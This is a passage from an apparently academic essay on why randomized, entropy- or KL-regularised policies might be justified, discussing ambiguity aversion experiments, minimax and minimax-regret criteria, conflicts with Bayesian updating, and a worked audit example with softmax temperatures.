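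Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, attribute the value of the coin to timing. In their model, Nature settles part of the uncertainty before the agent moves and the rest afterwards. Suppose the chance of green is either between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.7. Nature picks the range beforehand and the exact chance after seeing the bet. Betting only on green or only on yellow could win as little as 30% of the time. The coin guarantees 45%, because it hedges against the choice of range but not against the later choice of the exact chance.

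Raiffa also assumed that the bettor will accept the result of the toss. An ambiguity-averse person who tosses the coin and gets heads faces a bet she dislikes, and may want to toss again. This problem doesn't arise for software that samples from its policy. However, developers often train a random policy and then use only its most probable action. In the example, this lowers the guaranteed reward from 1.620 to 1.307.

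Kuzmics and colleagues varied whether subjects could bet on a real coin toss and how Raiffa's hedge was explained to them. In some groups, subjects could choose to have a third party toss a coin after the draw and the experimenter place the matching bet for them. In others, they could only imagine a toss. Some subjects watched a video describing the hedge colour by colour, some watched one describing it separately for heads and tails, and some watched both.

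| Explanation | Bet on white, no coin offered | Bet on white, coin offered | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Colour by colour | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Heads and tails separately | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

The two videos gave the same facts, yet the coin was much more popular after the colour-by-colour account, which supports Saito's point that people can see the toss either way. After either video, subjects bet on white far less often when someone else would carry out the hedge. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion appeals to more people on reflection than expected utility does. However, the groups had only 44 to 60 members, and the researchers thought of comparing those with and without a coin only after they had seen the data. Almost a quarter of those offered the coin still preferred a 49%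 chance to a 50% one, which no standard model of ambiguity aversion explains.

Baillon et al. (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found a similar division. Experimenters often ask subjects for several decisions and pay for one at random, which lets subjects hedge if they treat the decisions as a single problem. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects did so, and the rest treated each decision separately.

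### Objections to worst-case reasoning

Even with the right order of play, the agent has to care about the worst case. Berger (1985), in *Minimax Analysis*, concedes that doing so is inconsistent with standard axioms for rational choice, and that many Bayesians deny minimax analysis is of any interest. They object partly because the minimax rule ignores how likely the worst case is. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while another earns 100 unless something goes wrong, when it earns 0.99. A minimax agent that considers every probability of trouble possible takes the safe action, to avoid earning 0.01 less.

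Restricting the set of distributions answers part of this objection. If the agent knows that trouble has a probability of at most 1%, the risky action has an expected payoff of at least 99.01, so the agent takes it. Defenders can add that maxmin has its own axioms, so the dispute is over which axioms to accept. But the robust set for a KL penalty doesn't represent how likely each error is. An error at its edge counts the same as no error, and a designer who thinks large errors are improbable can express this only by lowering τ.

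A cautious alternative is minimax regret, which Kleine Buening and colleagues used. But it cannot rank policies over the KL robust set, because the set allows unlimited increases in any one reward, so every policy has unlimited worst-case regret.

To compare the two criteria, suppose instead that each of the nominal rewards, 2 and 1, may be wrong by up to 1 in either direction:

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
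|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Better action 75% of the time | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Softmax at τ = 1 (73.1%) | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Even mixture | 0.500 | 1.500 |

Maximising the worst-case reward gives no reason to randomise here, because both rewards can be low at once, but minimising the worst-case regret does. If the true rewards are 1 and 2, the apparently better action falls short by 1. If they are 3 and 0, the other action falls short by 3. Taking the apparently better action three times as often as the other balances the two regrets. If the errors can be as large as d, where d is more than 0.5, the best probability of taking that action is 1/2 + 1/(4d). The α-divergence with α = 2 gives the same policy at τ = d, so even this argument for randomising leads to a regulariser other than entropy.

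Minimax regret is also awkward because adding an action can reverse the order of the probabilities it gives the others. In the earlier example with two possible worlds, action A earns 1 or 0, action B earns 0 or 3, and the minimax-regret policy takes A 25% of the time. Now add an action C that earns 10 in the first world and loses 1,000 in the second. The best policy takes C only 0.6% of the time, but adding it raises the probability of A to 99.4% and lowers that of B to zero. C makes regret in the first world much larger, and A's regret there is slightly smaller than B's (9 against 10). Adding C does not change the policy that maximises worst-case reward. A softmax policy with fixed rewards also keeps the odds of A against B the same whatever other actions are available. Someone who values that stability therefore has a reason to reject minimax regret, but not yet a reason to maximise entropy.

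### Conflict with Bayesian updating

Grünwald and Dawid warn that maximum entropy is incompatible with Bayesian updating, citing Teddy Seidenfeld (1986) and Jos Uffink (1996). They also warn that their own theory inherits the problem. In the words of one of their referees, they "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

For example, a forecaster who knows only that a variable is −1, 0 or 1 gives each value a probability of 1/3. She expects to learn the variable's mean, m, and plans to switch to the maximum entropy distribution with that mean. Her probability for 0 will then be 1/3 if m is zero and lower otherwise (0.318 if m is 0.25, and 0.174 if m is 0.75). But a Bayesian's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so her plan is consistent only if she is already certain that m is zero.

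Using the Brier score reduces the conflict but does not remove it. The safest forecast under that score gives 0 a probability of 1/3 when m is between −2/3 and 2/3, and a lower probability outside that range. The forecaster now has to be certain only that m will fall within the range.

Cautious choices can also reverse after new information. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A maxmin agent prefers a bet on "black or yellow", which wins 2/3 of the time, to one on "red or yellow", which may win only 1/3 of the time. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, so she now prefers the bet on "red or yellow". She could have predicted this reversal, even though the news only rules out a case in which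 both bets win.

The soft Bellman recursion avoids such reversals within an episode because it limits the adversary separately in each state. The difficulty arises when the agent learns about the rewards. If repeated measurements established that two actions are worth 2 and 1, an agent with τ fixed at 1 would still take the worse one 26.9% of the time. Its robust set should shrink as evidence accumulates, but the duality doesn't specify how fast.

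### When the adversary does give a reason

The robust interpretation gives a designer a reason to add a KL penalty if four conditions hold. She must be able to specify the robust set before she knows the policy, so the set cannot change with the policy. The set must match errors that somebody has measured. Whatever determines the errors can respond to the policy but must not respond to the action drawn. Finally, the designer must care enough about the worst case to give up some average reward.

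Suppose an agent has ten actions, one with a nominal reward of 1.5 and nine with a nominal reward of 1. Past audits show that three of the ten rewards are 0.5 too high and seven are 0.5 too low, but not which. A rival who knows the policy can arrange which three are too high. With a uniform reference policy, all 120 possible arrangements satisfy the KL inequality when

(3 exp(0.5/τ) + 7 exp(−0.5/τ))/10 ≤ 1

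This holds when τ is at least 0.590, so the audits determine the lowest temperature at which the guarantee covers every arrangement. At that temperature, the softmax policy takes the top action 20.6% of the time and has a regularised value of 1.074.

| Policy | Worst case if the rival knows the policy | Worst case if the rival also knows the action | Average if all arrangements are equally likely |
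|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top action | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.700 |
| Softmax at τ = 0.590 | 1.221 | 0.603 | 1.303 |
| Even mixture | 1.250 | 0.550 | 1.250 |

The softmax policy's true worst case is better than its guarantee of 1.074, because the KL set also contains many errors that the audits rule out. For the same reason, the even mixture is a slightly better defence. Compared with always taking the top action, the softmax policy raises the worst case by 0.221 against a rival who knows only the policy, but lowers the average reward by 0.397 if there is no rival and every arrangement is equally likely.
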